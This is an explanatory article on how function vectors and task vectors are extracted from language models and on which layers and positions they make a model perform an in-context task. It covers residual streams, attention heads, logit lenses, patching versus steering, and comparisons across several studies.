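# Function vectors and task vectors: at which layers and positions a language model can use an inserted task

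## What happens inside a language model when it learns a task from examples in the prompt?

Function vectors and task vectors are lists of numbers that researchers take from inside a language model while it processes a prompt full of worked examples. Each vector represents the task that the examples have in common. Inserting the vector into the same model while it processes a prompt with no examples can make the model do the task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) independently reported this. The vectors work only at some layers of the model and some positions in the prompt, and researchers still disagree about why.

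Both findings rely on in-context learning, which means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Hendel and colleagues use the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model continues with "Yellow". Each worked pair is a demonstration, and the new input at the end is the query. A prompt with several demonstrations is usually called *few-shot*.

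### From the prompt to the next word

A model given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, awake →" first splits it into tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its vocabulary. The split can depend on spacing. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) mentions that the name Ralph is one token when a space comes before it and two ("R" and "alph") when none does. In this example, we can safely count each word, comma and arrow as one token, which makes ten. The model predicts the next word at the position of the tenth token, the last arrow.

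The model looks up a starting vector, called the embedding, for each token. An embedding has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The model then revises these vectors, one layer after another. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that Todd and colleagues used for much of their work, has 28 layers. The vector that the layers revise at a position is called the residual stream at that position, and its value after a particular layer is called the state at that layer.

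Each layer contains attention heads (16 in GPT-J) and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last arrow can read the state over "cold" and write something derived from it into the state over the arrow. Heads read only from their own position and earlier ones, so the state over "hot" cannot depend on "awake". The MLP works within a single position. It multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

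The non-linear function lets an MLP respond to combinations of inputs. Suppose one of its units computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is 1 if the state encodes "the query is *awake*", *b* is 1 if it encodes "the task is opposites", and each is 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it can push the model towards "asleep" only when the state holds both pieces of information. Real models use the same principle but spread the work over many units.

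Heads and MLPs write by adding. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, slightly simplified, the state after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J) + m(ℓ)

where each *a* is the output of one of the layer's J heads and *m* is the output of its MLP. In words: new state = old state + head outputs + MLP output. Unrolled from the bottom, the rule makes the last state equal to the embedding plus everything that any head or MLP wrote at that position. The model rescales this sum (a step known as layer normalisation, which also comes before each component reads the stream) and multiplies it by the output matrix, also known as the unembedding. Out comes one score per token in the vocabulary, the logit. If the model has picked up the task, "asleep" gets the highest.

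Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a vector added at layer 9 is still a term in the sum at layer 28. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, in which information persists unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints of deletion in some MLP neurons, whose output weights pointed nearly opposite to their input weights, and in some attention heads, which mainly attended to their own position and wrote back roughly the negative of what they read there.

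"Persists" is easy to over-read, though. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, points out that adding a vector *v* at one layer also changes what every later head and MLP receives, and that these respond non-linearly. Counting layers from 1, an addition after layer 9 of 28 gives

h′(28) = h(28) + v + Δ(10) + Δ(11) + … + Δ(28)

where each Δ is the change that *v* causes, directly or through the layers before, in what that layer writes. The update rule fixes the term *v*. It says nothing about the size or direction of the nineteen Δ terms, and only experiments can settle those. So the rule guarantees that later layers can get at an added vector, and leaves open whether any of them makes use of it.

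### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head's computation has two parts. The first determines how much attention each position gets. The head computes a query vector (unrelated to the query in the prompt) from the state at the last arrow, and a key vector from the state at each position it can attend to. The better a position's key vector matches the query vector, the more attention that position gets. The attention weights sum to 1, so they might be 0.5 on "cold", 0.4 on "short" and 0.1 on everything else combined.

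The second part decides what the head copies. Here the head multiplies each state by a value matrix, averages the results with the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix of its own. Written out for position *i*,

head output(i) = Σⱼ A(i,j) · W_O W_V · x(j)

with A(i,j) the attention that position *i* pays to position *j*, and x(j) the state there. The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit (for output and value). It determines which features of an attended state travel to the new position and in what altered form. A head usually works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so it can read and write no more than a small slice of a wide stream.

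Elhage and colleagues found that the split has a side effect in models with a single attention layer. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The word just before the predicted one ("in" or "at") affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep". In either case, the head copies the same information from "keep", which raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay".

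Multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table of how attending to each token changes the scores of all tokens. By a summary measure of that table, 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' small models were mostly copying, meaning that they raised the score of the token they attended to. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its analysis of small models on the same two circuits.

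A vector inserted over the last arrow can therefore affect a later head in two ways. It can change the head's query vector and so redirect its attention, for example towards "awake". The head can also attend to the arrow itself and carry part of the vector through its OV circuit.

### Reading a state with the logit lens

Nothing labels the numbers in a state halfway up the stack. The logit lens is a cheap way of reading them. It takes the state at some middle layer, applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix as though the stack ended there, and ranks the tokens by score. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the update rule by setting everything that later layers would add to zero:

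logit lens of h(ℓ) = Norm[h(ℓ)] · W_U

where W_U is the output matrix. *What do your logits know?* (2026) defines it in much the same way, as the model's prediction at a layer if nothing more were added to the stream.

In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the readings approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. This fits *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the model as refining one representation step by step rather than making a single leap at the end. On the example prompt, the readings at the last arrow might be loosely related words in the middle layers and "asleep" only in later layers.

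The lens works less well on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction was often the *input* token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others, with a measured bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the same measure was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models. They give two explanations. Layers at different depths may represent the same feature differently. Also, what the later layers add does not average out to zero, so leaving it out distorts the reading.

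Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small trained correction at each layer (a matrix and an offset) so that the decoded state matches the final output as closely as possible. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a third variant, the J-lens, which decodes a state using its average effect on the final layer. With all three lenses, a readable result is stronger evidence than an unreadable one. If the logit lens shows "asleep" at layer 15, the state there already favours "asleep" under the model's own output matrix, but if it shows nonsense, the information may still be there in a form that only later layers can decode.

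### Replacing and adding

A lens reads the state without changing it. To test whether a state *causes* an answer, researchers change it mid-run and observe the output. The two common methods, by the current names that *MicroLens* uses, are patching, which replaces a state with its value from another prompt, and steering, which adds a direction to it.

A toy residual stream with only two numbers shows the difference. The first number records the query word and the second records the task. When the prompt is just "awake →", with no examples, the state at the arrow is (3, 0), because the prompt contains the query but doesn't specify the task. The inserted vector's second number is 5, which represents the task. Its first number is 0 if the vector carries only the task, or −2 if it also carries a trace of the query from the prompt it came from.

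| Inserted vector | State after replacing | State after adding |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 5), task only | (0, 5) | (3, 5) |
| (−2, 5), task and a foreign query | (−2, 5) | (1, 5) |

Replacing the state at a position erases everything it held, including the 3 that stood for "awake". But the state over the word "awake" itself is unchanged, so an attention head in a later layer can fetch the query again from there. Hendel and colleagues relied on this when they ran the model on a query and an arrow and overwrote the arrow's state at a chosen layer. They noted that the arrow could have been any token, since the patch overrides it.

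Adding a vector preserves the old state, since subtracting the same vector would recover it exactly. Todd and colleagues insert their function vectors this way, as h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + v. But the added vector can interfere with the old state, as in the lower right cell, where its −2 has turned a clear 3 into a doubtful 1. The vector's size also matters, because the state is rescaled before each layer reads it. If we add (0, 500) instead of (0, 5), the 3 is still there, but after normalisation the next layer receives almost nothing of it.

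### What the model does without the vector

To judge an insertion, one has to know how often the model would have been right anyway. Two kinds of prompt supply that baseline.

In research on function vectors and task vectors, a zero-shot prompt contains only the query, such as "awake →", with no demonstrations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, uses the term for prompts that also include an instruction in plain language. With such prompts, GPT-3 scored 81.5 on the question-answering test CoQA, compared with 85.0 with demonstrations. A bare "awake →" doesn't indicate that the task is to give the opposite. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on bare queries from six tasks, using only queries it answered correctly when it first saw ten demonstrations, and it got an average of 5.5% right.

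A shuffled-label prompt keeps the demonstrations but pairs the inputs with the wrong outputs, as in "hot → short, tall → cold, awake →". GPT-J still averaged 39.1% on these prompts, which show the format and the kind of word that counts as an answer. Todd and colleagues also acknowledge earlier work showing that a model can guess some tasks from incorrect labels. A vector's success on shuffled labels may therefore be due partly to the prompt. A zero-shot prompt provides much less information about the task, so zero-shot results are better evidence of the vector's own effect.

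Todd and colleagues added function vectors to GPT-J at layer 9 of 28, and zero-shot accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The same kind of vector has almost no effect when added at a late layer, such as layer 24. This is odd if the residual stream carries forward whatever is added to it, because a vector added at layer 24 is still a term in the final sum and has only four layers left that could cancel it.

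## How are task vectors and function vectors extracted?

The two 2023 methods produce different vectors, and whether a late layer can use an inserted vector depends partly on what the vector contains. Hendel and colleagues copy the whole residual-stream state from one position in one prompt. Todd and colleagues choose a few attention heads by experiment and add up their average outputs.

### Task vectors: one state from one prompt

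Hendel and colleagues start from a hypothesis about in-context learning. Call the demonstrations S and the query x. A model that receives both could do almost anything with them, such as comparing the query with each demonstration right up to the last layer. The hypothesis is that it does something simpler:

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

Here T([S, x]) is the model's output for the full prompt. A denotes the layers up to some layer L, which turn the demonstrations S into a single vector θ, the task vector. f denotes the remaining layers, which apply θ to the query x without using the demonstrations again.

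An ordinary run doesn't separate the two. While the first L layers build up the state at the last arrow, their attention heads can read the query, so θ may depend on x. The layers after L can also still read the demonstrations, so f may depend on S. Hendel and colleagues remove both possibilities as follows:

1. Write a prompt with the demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
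2. Run the model and record the state at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
3. Write a second prompt with only the real query, "Corn →".
4. Run the model on it, overwrite the arrow's state after layer L with θ, and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "Yellow", it got the task from θ and the query from the word "Corn".

Without a dummy query, the vector would come from a prompt that ended in the real query, "Corn →", and the model might already have computed "Yellow" by layer L. Overwriting the arrow in the second prompt would then carry "Yellow" across, and the result would look like a success even though the later layers had applied no task. With "Plum" as the dummy, a copied answer would be "Purple", which counts as an error. θ may still contain a trace of the dummy query, but that trace can't help the model answer the real one. Hendel and colleagues also tried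 blocking attention to the query altogether, but this performed poorly.

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested how much the task vector θ varies by extracting 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. The dummy query therefore has a limited influence on the vector as a whole, although a small trace of it could still affect a later layer.

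Step 3 is artificial because demonstrations normally stay in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues therefore also tested leaving demonstrations of one task in place while inserting the vector of another. With demonstrations of "give the next letter" and a vector for "make it upper case", the model produced the upper-case letter 77% of the time. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With a third pair, it performed the inserted task 78% of the time. The later layers had access to the demonstrations in all these runs, but the output mostly matched the inserted task. This supports the division into A and f, at least for three pairs of simple tasks.

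The hypothesis does not specify the layer L. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers and chose the one with the best accuracy on a development set (examples reserved for such choices).

### Function vectors: the summed outputs of a few heads

A task vector contains everything that the heads and MLPs wrote at the arrow up to layer L, including anything unrelated to the task. Todd and colleagues began with a similar vector. They averaged the last-token state over many few-shot antonym prompts and added the average to zero-shot prompts. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked for the components that supply the useful part of the state, searching only attention heads because these move information from the demonstrations to the last token.

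Their method is causal mediation analysis: change the output of one component, leave the others alone, and measure what happens to the answer. It begins with an average for every head. For each task *t*, they take 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, all of which the model answers correctly, and average what head *j* of layer ℓ writes at the last token:

ā(ℓ,j) = (1/100) · Σₚ a(ℓ,j)(p)

The 100 prompts have different queries, so averaging over them should remove most of the information specific to any single query. Averaging therefore partly serves the same purpose as the dummy query in Hendel and colleagues' method.

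Next, the model runs on a shuffled-label prompt p̃. During this run, Todd and colleagues replace the output of one head with that head's average from the correct prompts. The head's score on this prompt is the gain in the probability of the right answer *y*:

CIE(ℓ,j) = P(y | p̃, with ā(ℓ,j) in place of a(ℓ,j)) − P(y | p̃)

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. A head that carries the task should have a positive CIE, because its average output restores information that the shuffled labels destroyed. Todd and colleagues measure the CIE on 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks in GPT-J and take the mean, called the average indirect effect. Each head requires a separate run on each prompt, so scoring all 448 heads takes about 200,000 runs (448 × 25 × 18).

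Finally, they rank the heads by this mean and add up the averages of the top ten:

v(t) = Σ ā(ℓ,j), summed over the ten highest-scoring heads

The ranking pools all 18 tasks, so the same ten heads are used for every task and only their averages differ between tasks. Ten was a practical choice, since accuracy on most tasks in GPT-J levelled off at around ten heads, although some tasks kept improving with more. In larger models, the number of heads used grows roughly in proportion to the model's total, from 20 of 1,024 in Llama 2 7B to 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.

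Even the best single head in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.053 on average, and the best in Llama 2 70B by about 0.037. The method scores heads one at a time, although the vector depends on several acting together, so two heads that help only in combination could both get a low score.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In this example with invented numbers, a model has three heads, A, B and C, which we score on two shuffled prompts for the antonym task. Without intervention, the right answer has a probability of 0.10 on prompt 1 and 0.20 on prompt 2. The last column uses the toy residual stream from earlier, in which the first number represents the query word and the second represents the task.

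| Head replaced by its average | Probability on prompt 1 | Probability on prompt 2 | Mean gain | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.32 | (0.20 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.16 | (1, 3) |
| B | 0.13 | 0.17 | (0.03 − 0.03) / 2 = 0 | (4, 0) |
| C | 0.18 | 0.30 | (0.08 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.09 | (−1, 2) |

If we keep the top two heads, A and C, the function vector is (1, 3) + (−1, 2) = (0, 5). Adding it to the state (3, 0) at the arrow of "awake →" gives (3, 5), which keeps the query intact and adds the task.

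Head B's output is large but unrelated to the task, and its score excludes it from the sum. If we add the outputs of all three heads instead, the vector is (4, 5) and the state becomes (7, 5), which no longer records "awake" correctly. An averaged state has the same problem because it includes every head's output. Replacing the old state instead of adding to it avoids part of this problem, because the old state is erased first.

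### How well the vectors work

Hendel and colleagues tested seven models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks. The tasks covered letters and lists, translation, grammar and facts, and all had one-token answers. With the inserted vectors, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their few-shot accuracy, while the query alone reached only 10 to 20%. Averaged across tasks, LLaMA 13B's accuracy was 87% with demonstrations, 79% with the task vector and 15% with neither.

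The average conceals large differences between tasks. LLaMA 13B put verbs into the past tense 100% of the time with the vector and 1% without it. On "give the previous letter", it scored 34% with the vector and 50% with demonstrations. Some tasks were also easy to guess without the vector. When LLaMA 30B saw only a list and an arrow, it gave the first item 96% of the time, so the vector could add at most 4 percentage points.

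Todd and colleagues' main results come from six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals. The rise from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J is an average over these six, and in Llama 2 70B the function vector raised zero-shot accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. On 34 further tasks, the vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. Accuracy again varied widely between tasks. In one set of GPT-J results, it was 83.2% for capital cities and 19.7% for the past tense.

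The vectors also work in prompts that look very different from those used to extract them. GPT-J continued the prompt *The word "x", means* with an antonym of x only 1.5% of the time. With the antonym vector, it produced one within five tokens 55.2% of the time.

On the six tasks, the averaged state scored only 9.5% in zero-shot prompts, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. This comparison may be unfair, because Todd and colleagues report it among results for a fixed layer, layer 9 in GPT-J, and don't describe searching for the layer that works best for the averaged state. In their own antonym result, the averaged state scored 24.3% at layer 12. The function vector scored 48.2% on antonyms, so its lead on that task is about two to one rather than six to one. It is unclear how far the gap would shrink on the other five tasks.

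We can't infer much from the 9.5% about the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues either. They replace the arrow's state rather than adding to it, use a single prompt rather than an average, and choose the layer by accuracy. The two papers' headline numbers are also hard to compare directly because the tasks, prompt formats and test queries differ.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, ran both methods on the same data in GPT-J and the more recent Qwen3-4B. They tested antonyms and two tasks on negated sentences, using only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations. Both kinds of vector worked well for picking out the negation word (such as "not"), with accuracy of around 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Finding the part of the sentence that the negation applies to was much harder, with accuracy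 between 0 and 50%. Task vectors did better than function vectors there, so selecting heads does not always improve on copying the whole state.

Pythia 2.8B provides similar evidence. Per-task results from Hendel and colleagues imply that task vectors kept about 87% of this model's few-shot accuracy. But when Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, added function vectors to shuffled-label prompts in 12 models, performance generally recovered except in Pythia 2.8B. They suggest that its heads may be too narrow, at 80 dimensions compared with 128 in similar models. The test conditions differ, but this model does seem to form a usable task representation that the sum of a few heads fails to capture.

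### Where the chosen heads are

In GPT-J, most of the ten heads are in the early-middle layers. In GPT-NeoX, the highest-scoring heads cluster between layers 10 and 20 of 44, and in the Llama 2 models they are nearer the middle of the network. On few-shot prompts, the ten GPT-J heads attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations ("cold" and "short" in the running example).

However, one outlier among GPT-J's ten heads is in layer 24. When Todd and colleagues add the function vector at layer 9, this head's contribution enters the stream 15 layers early. They justify the sum by noting that nearby layers share a vector space, but layers 9 and 24 are not close. So they also tried adding each head's average at its own layer. Across the six tasks, this worked about as well as the single vector, though it was worse for English to French and better for the past tense.

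A more recent comparison favours separate insertion. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using instructions such as "Find the antonym" instead of demonstrations. Inserting each head's average at the head's own location was more accurate in every case than inserting the summed vector at its best layer, by up to 15.6 percentage points. The models and prompts both differ from those of Todd and colleagues, so either could explain why GPT-J showed no such advantage. Still, a summed vector can lose something that the same heads supply when each acts at its usual depth.

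### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before 2023, researchers usually explained in-context learning with induction heads, which are a different kind of attention head from function-vector heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains "blue kettle" and later "blue" again, the head attends to "kettle" and raises its score as the next token. Function-vector heads attend to the outputs of demonstrations in a similar way, but Todd and colleagues found that only three of their ten GPT-J function-vector heads also behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

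Yin and Steinhardt scored every attention head in 12 models (70 million to 7 billion parameters) in two ways. The induction score is the share of attention that a head gives to the correct earlier token when a random sequence of 50 tokens repeats. The function-vector score is the causal effect that Todd and colleagues use. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The function-vector heads were slightly deeper on average than the induction heads. The two scores are still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

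This correlation affects the results of disabling heads. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the output of selected heads with its average over the whole task dataset, which removes the information specific to a prompt. Disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy, though by less than disabling function-vector heads. They then repeated the experiment but spared any induction head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and any function-vector head in the top 2% by induction score. Disabling the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably, but in models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced it no more than disabling random heads.

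This result follows partly from the method, because the function-vector score already measures a head's effect on few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and measuring the damage on 19 others. Their second measure, used in earlier work on induction heads, was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, so part of the earlier disagreement came from two different meanings of "in-context learning".

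The two kinds of head also appear at different times in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start with high induction scores that later fall, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction is a simpler early version of the function-vector mechanism. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads have low induction scores throughout training.

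Which heads count as function-vector heads depends on the scoring method. Pham and colleagues compared the causal score with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the model's answer backwards through the network in one pass and assigns each component a share of the credit. They picked the heads whose attention to the task-defining words (such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city") received the most credit. This method was about 500 times faster than the causal score, and its accuracy was up to 19.4 percentage points higher when one set of heads was used for all tasks. When heads were chosen separately for each task, the causal score did about as well. The two methods selected mostly different heads, and the heads selected by both were all in the middle layers.

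## At which layers does inserting the vector make the model do the task?

In the 2023 experiments, both kinds of vector worked best when inserted below the upper layers, and function vectors had almost no effect in the late layers. In later experiments, vectors that represent instructions, such as "use only capital letters", worked best further up. In some models, no layer gave good results.

### What a layer sweep measures

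A layer sweep measures the model's accuracy with the vector inserted at each layer in turn. The researcher inserts the vector at the first layer, runs the model on a set of test queries and records the share it answers correctly, then repeats this for each remaining layer. The layer window is the range of insertion layers where accuracy is well above zero-shot accuracy.

High accuracy at layer 9 means that the layers after it can combine the vector with the query and produce the right answer. Low accuracy could mean that too few layers remain to do the task, that the vector is too weak at that depth, or that the later layers don't respond to that kind of vector. The sweep alone isn't enough to determine which.

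Layer sweeps can also differ in what they vary. Todd and colleagues keep the function vector fixed and move only the insertion layer. Hendel and colleagues copy the state after layer L in one run and insert it after layer L in another, so the source layer and the insertion layer change together. In their sweep, a low score at layer 3 could mean that later layers can't use a task vector inserted there, or that the state after layer 3 doesn't represent the task yet.

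Their method also guarantees failure at the last layer. Overwriting the arrow's state there with the one from the "Plum" prompt completely determines the output, so the model gives its answer for "Plum" whatever the real query is. Adding a function vector at the last layer does not guarantee failure, because the sum still includes the state computed from the real query. A drop in accuracy at late layers is therefore more informative in Todd and colleagues' sweep.

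### The 2023 sweeps

Hendel and colleagues averaged accuracy over their 18 tasks and plotted it for each layer of LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, which have 32, 40 and 60 layers. All three curves peak at what they call "a similar intermediate layer". The curves for GPT-J and three Pythia models, which have 28 to 36 layers, look similar.

The paper doesn't list the peak layers, so "similar" could mean a similar layer number or a similar fraction of depth. If all three LLaMA models peaked at layer 15, the peaks would be at 47%, 38% and 25% of their depth, and forming the task vector would take a fixed number of layers. If they all peaked at 40% of their depth, the peaks would be at layers 13, 16 and 24, and forming the vector would take a fixed share of the network. The wording fits the first reading better and doesn't justify giving one fraction of depth for all three models.

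Todd and colleagues added function vectors at the last token of zero-shot prompts in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2, including the 80-layer Llama 2 70B, and plotted accuracy by layer for each of their six main tasks. Across tasks, architectures and model sizes, accuracy rose well above the baseline when they added the vector at early-middle layers, and fell sharply when they added it at late layers. English-to-French translation remained difficult for GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B even at good layers, although accuracy was much higher than without the vector.

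The main results come from inserting the vector at the same layer for every task within each model: layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. These layers are all at 32 to 34% of the model's depth. The reported averages might have been higher with the best layer for each task.

The averaged state in GPT-J resembles Hendel and colleagues' task vector in that it is inserted at the same layer it was taken from. The antonym result that Todd and colleagues highlight for it is at layer 12, or 43% of the model's depth. A whole state may work better at somewhat later layers than a function vector because it has to accumulate the task information first, whereas a function vector is complete at any insertion layer.

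### How the window depends on the settings

The following numbers are invented. They show accuracy, in percent, for a model with 28 layers and a zero-shot accuracy of 5%.

| Insertion layer | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector as extracted | 35 | 50 | 57 | 48 | 30 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Vector multiplied by 4 | 20 | 38 | 52 | 55 | 47 | 31 | 15 | 8 |

A statement that a vector "stops working at layer 15" means little without the accuracy threshold used. In the first row, accuracy peaks at 57% at layer 9. The window runs from layer 2 to layer 15 if it includes every tested layer with at least half the peak accuracy, and extends to layer 18 if it includes every layer at least 10 percentage points above zero-shot accuracy. Only layer 9 qualifies if the threshold is 90% of the peak.

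In the second row, the model and the vector's direction are the same as in the first, but a scaling factor moves the peak to layer 12, and the half-peak window runs from layer 5 to layer 18. Such a shift is plausible because layer normalisation makes the vector's effect depend on its length relative to the state. If the state has length 50 at layer 9 and 200 at layer 24, a vector of length 20 is 40% as long as the state at layer 9 but only 10% as long at layer 24. Multiplying the vector by 4 restores the 40% at layer 24, but makes it longer than the state at layer 9, where it may drown out the query.

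Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, searched over both layers and scaling factors. Each of their function vectors comes from a single prompt instead of an average over many. They add the vector *v*, multiplied by a factor α, to a zero-shot prompt at layer ℓ, and score it by its best result:

Acc_max(v) = max over ℓ and α of Acc(ℓ, α)

The factors went up to 30 for Gemma 2 9B and 27B, but only to 4 for Llama 3.2 1B. They used this score to test whether the vector from a prompt is roughly a weighted sum of vectors from its individual demonstrations. In Gemma 2 2B, the sum closely matched the direction of the real vector (average cosine similarity of at least 0.925) and recovered most of its accuracy. However, the score can't show whether the two vectors work at the same depth, because a vector that reaches 60% only at layer 4 gets the same score as one that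 reaches 60% only at layer 9.

Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as stable in early layers, highest at around one third of the depth and sharply lower after that, but they cite Todd and colleagues for this pattern and use it to decide where to search. In Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B and in Llama 3.2 1B, their search ends at 31 to 35% of the depth, so it can't confirm the later drop in these models.

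In two other models, they searched much further, to layer 19 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 22 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or about 68% of the depth in both. They don't explain the difference. Some vectors in these models may have needed later layers, but the extended search doesn't prove that the best layer was late.

The number of test queries also limits how precisely a sweep can locate the peak. With 50 queries and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. If layer 9 scores 2 points higher than layer 12, the difference could easily be due to chance, and another 50 queries could reverse it.

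Choosing the best layer and reporting its accuracy on the same queries inflates that accuracy. If 32 layers all had a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors on 50 queries, the best would score about 65% on average. Real sweeps usually use the same queries at every layer, so the layers' errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on a development set, as Hendel and colleagues did, prevents this inflation if the final test uses different queries, but it doesn't make the location of the peak any more certain.

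### Vectors for instructions peak later

Todd and colleagues found their pattern on tasks with short answers, such as antonyms and capital cities. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for instructions that apply to a whole response. It used six tasks from IFEval, a collection of instructions that a program can check. One task requires a response without commas, and another requires one in English capital letters.

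They ran an instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction, subtracted the second state from the first and averaged the differences. This gives a vector for the instruction, which they inserted into different layers of the corresponding base model, Llama 3.2 3B. They measured how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

R = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (instruction-tuned accuracy − base accuracy)

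If the base model follows the instruction 20% of the time, the instruction-tuned model 80%, and the base model with the vector 50%, then R = (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.5. In all six tasks, R peaked in the middle-to-late layers.

This result shows that one third of the depth is not the best place for every kind of vector, but it doesn't show why. Possible reasons are that the vectors come from instructions instead of demonstrations, that they come from a different model than the one that receives them, and that the behaviour has to last for many tokens. The model itself could matter too, since Llama 3.2 3B is one of the two models in which Wang and colleagues extended their search to 68% of the depth.

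One possible explanation is that some instructions require less computation after the insertion. Turning "awake" into "asleep" requires the later layers to find a particular word that depends on the query, whereas avoiding commas only requires them to lower the scores of a few tokens at each step. Sun and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it fits some of their tasks better than others. For example, dividing a response into several sections seems to require more than changing a few scores.

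There is evidence that the vector still needs processing in the layers after the insertion. On the capital-letters task, disabling important MLP neurons in these layers quickly destroyed performance. Copying the activations of such neurons from the instruction-tuned model into the base model restored much of the performance. A later peak therefore doesn't mean that the vector can produce the behaviour without further processing.

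Sun and colleagues also kept only these six IFEval tasks because the vectors for the others were too weak to use. The late peak was therefore found only for instructions on which this method works, and it gives little evidence about which layers would be best for the other vectors.

### Models in which no layer works well

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers 36 models from 14 families and 11 tasks: antonyms, past tense, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer. For function vectors, they also tried eight head counts, from 2 to 1,024, and eight scaling factors, from 0.5 to 64.

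They divided the model's best accuracy with the vector by its accuracy with five demonstrations. The table gives the share of model-task combinations whose ratio exceeded each level.

| Vector | Over 50% of five-shot accuracy | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
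| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the full search, function vectors failed to recover more than half of five-shot accuracy in 24% of model-task combinations, and task vectors failed to do so in 31%. Da Silva and colleagues report that the vectors are ineffective at all layers of some models, but their percentages count combinations, so we can't tell from them in how many models both methods failed.

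A poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain the failures, since the search included every layer. For a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, the function-vector search covers 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 settings, with 50 test pairs for each task. Taking the best of so many noisy results makes the vectors look better than they are, so the share of successes is more likely too high than too low, at least for the settings in the search.

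Per-task results from Hendel and colleagues in 2023 imply that task vectors in LLaMA 13B kept at least 75% of few-shot accuracy on 17 of 18 tasks. Across the wider range of models, only 54% of combinations exceeded that level.

Part of the contrast could come from the choice of tasks. Eight of Da Silva and colleagues' 11 tasks are translation, and four of those are from English into another language, which worked poorly with function vectors in many models. Translation from English was also difficult for some of the models in Hendel and colleagues' 2023 paper. In Pythia 2.8B, their task vector scored 26% on English to Spanish, compared with 76% with demonstrations. On Spanish to English, it scored 76%, compared with 82% with demonstrations. Only two of their 18 tasks were translation from English, so results like these affected their average less.

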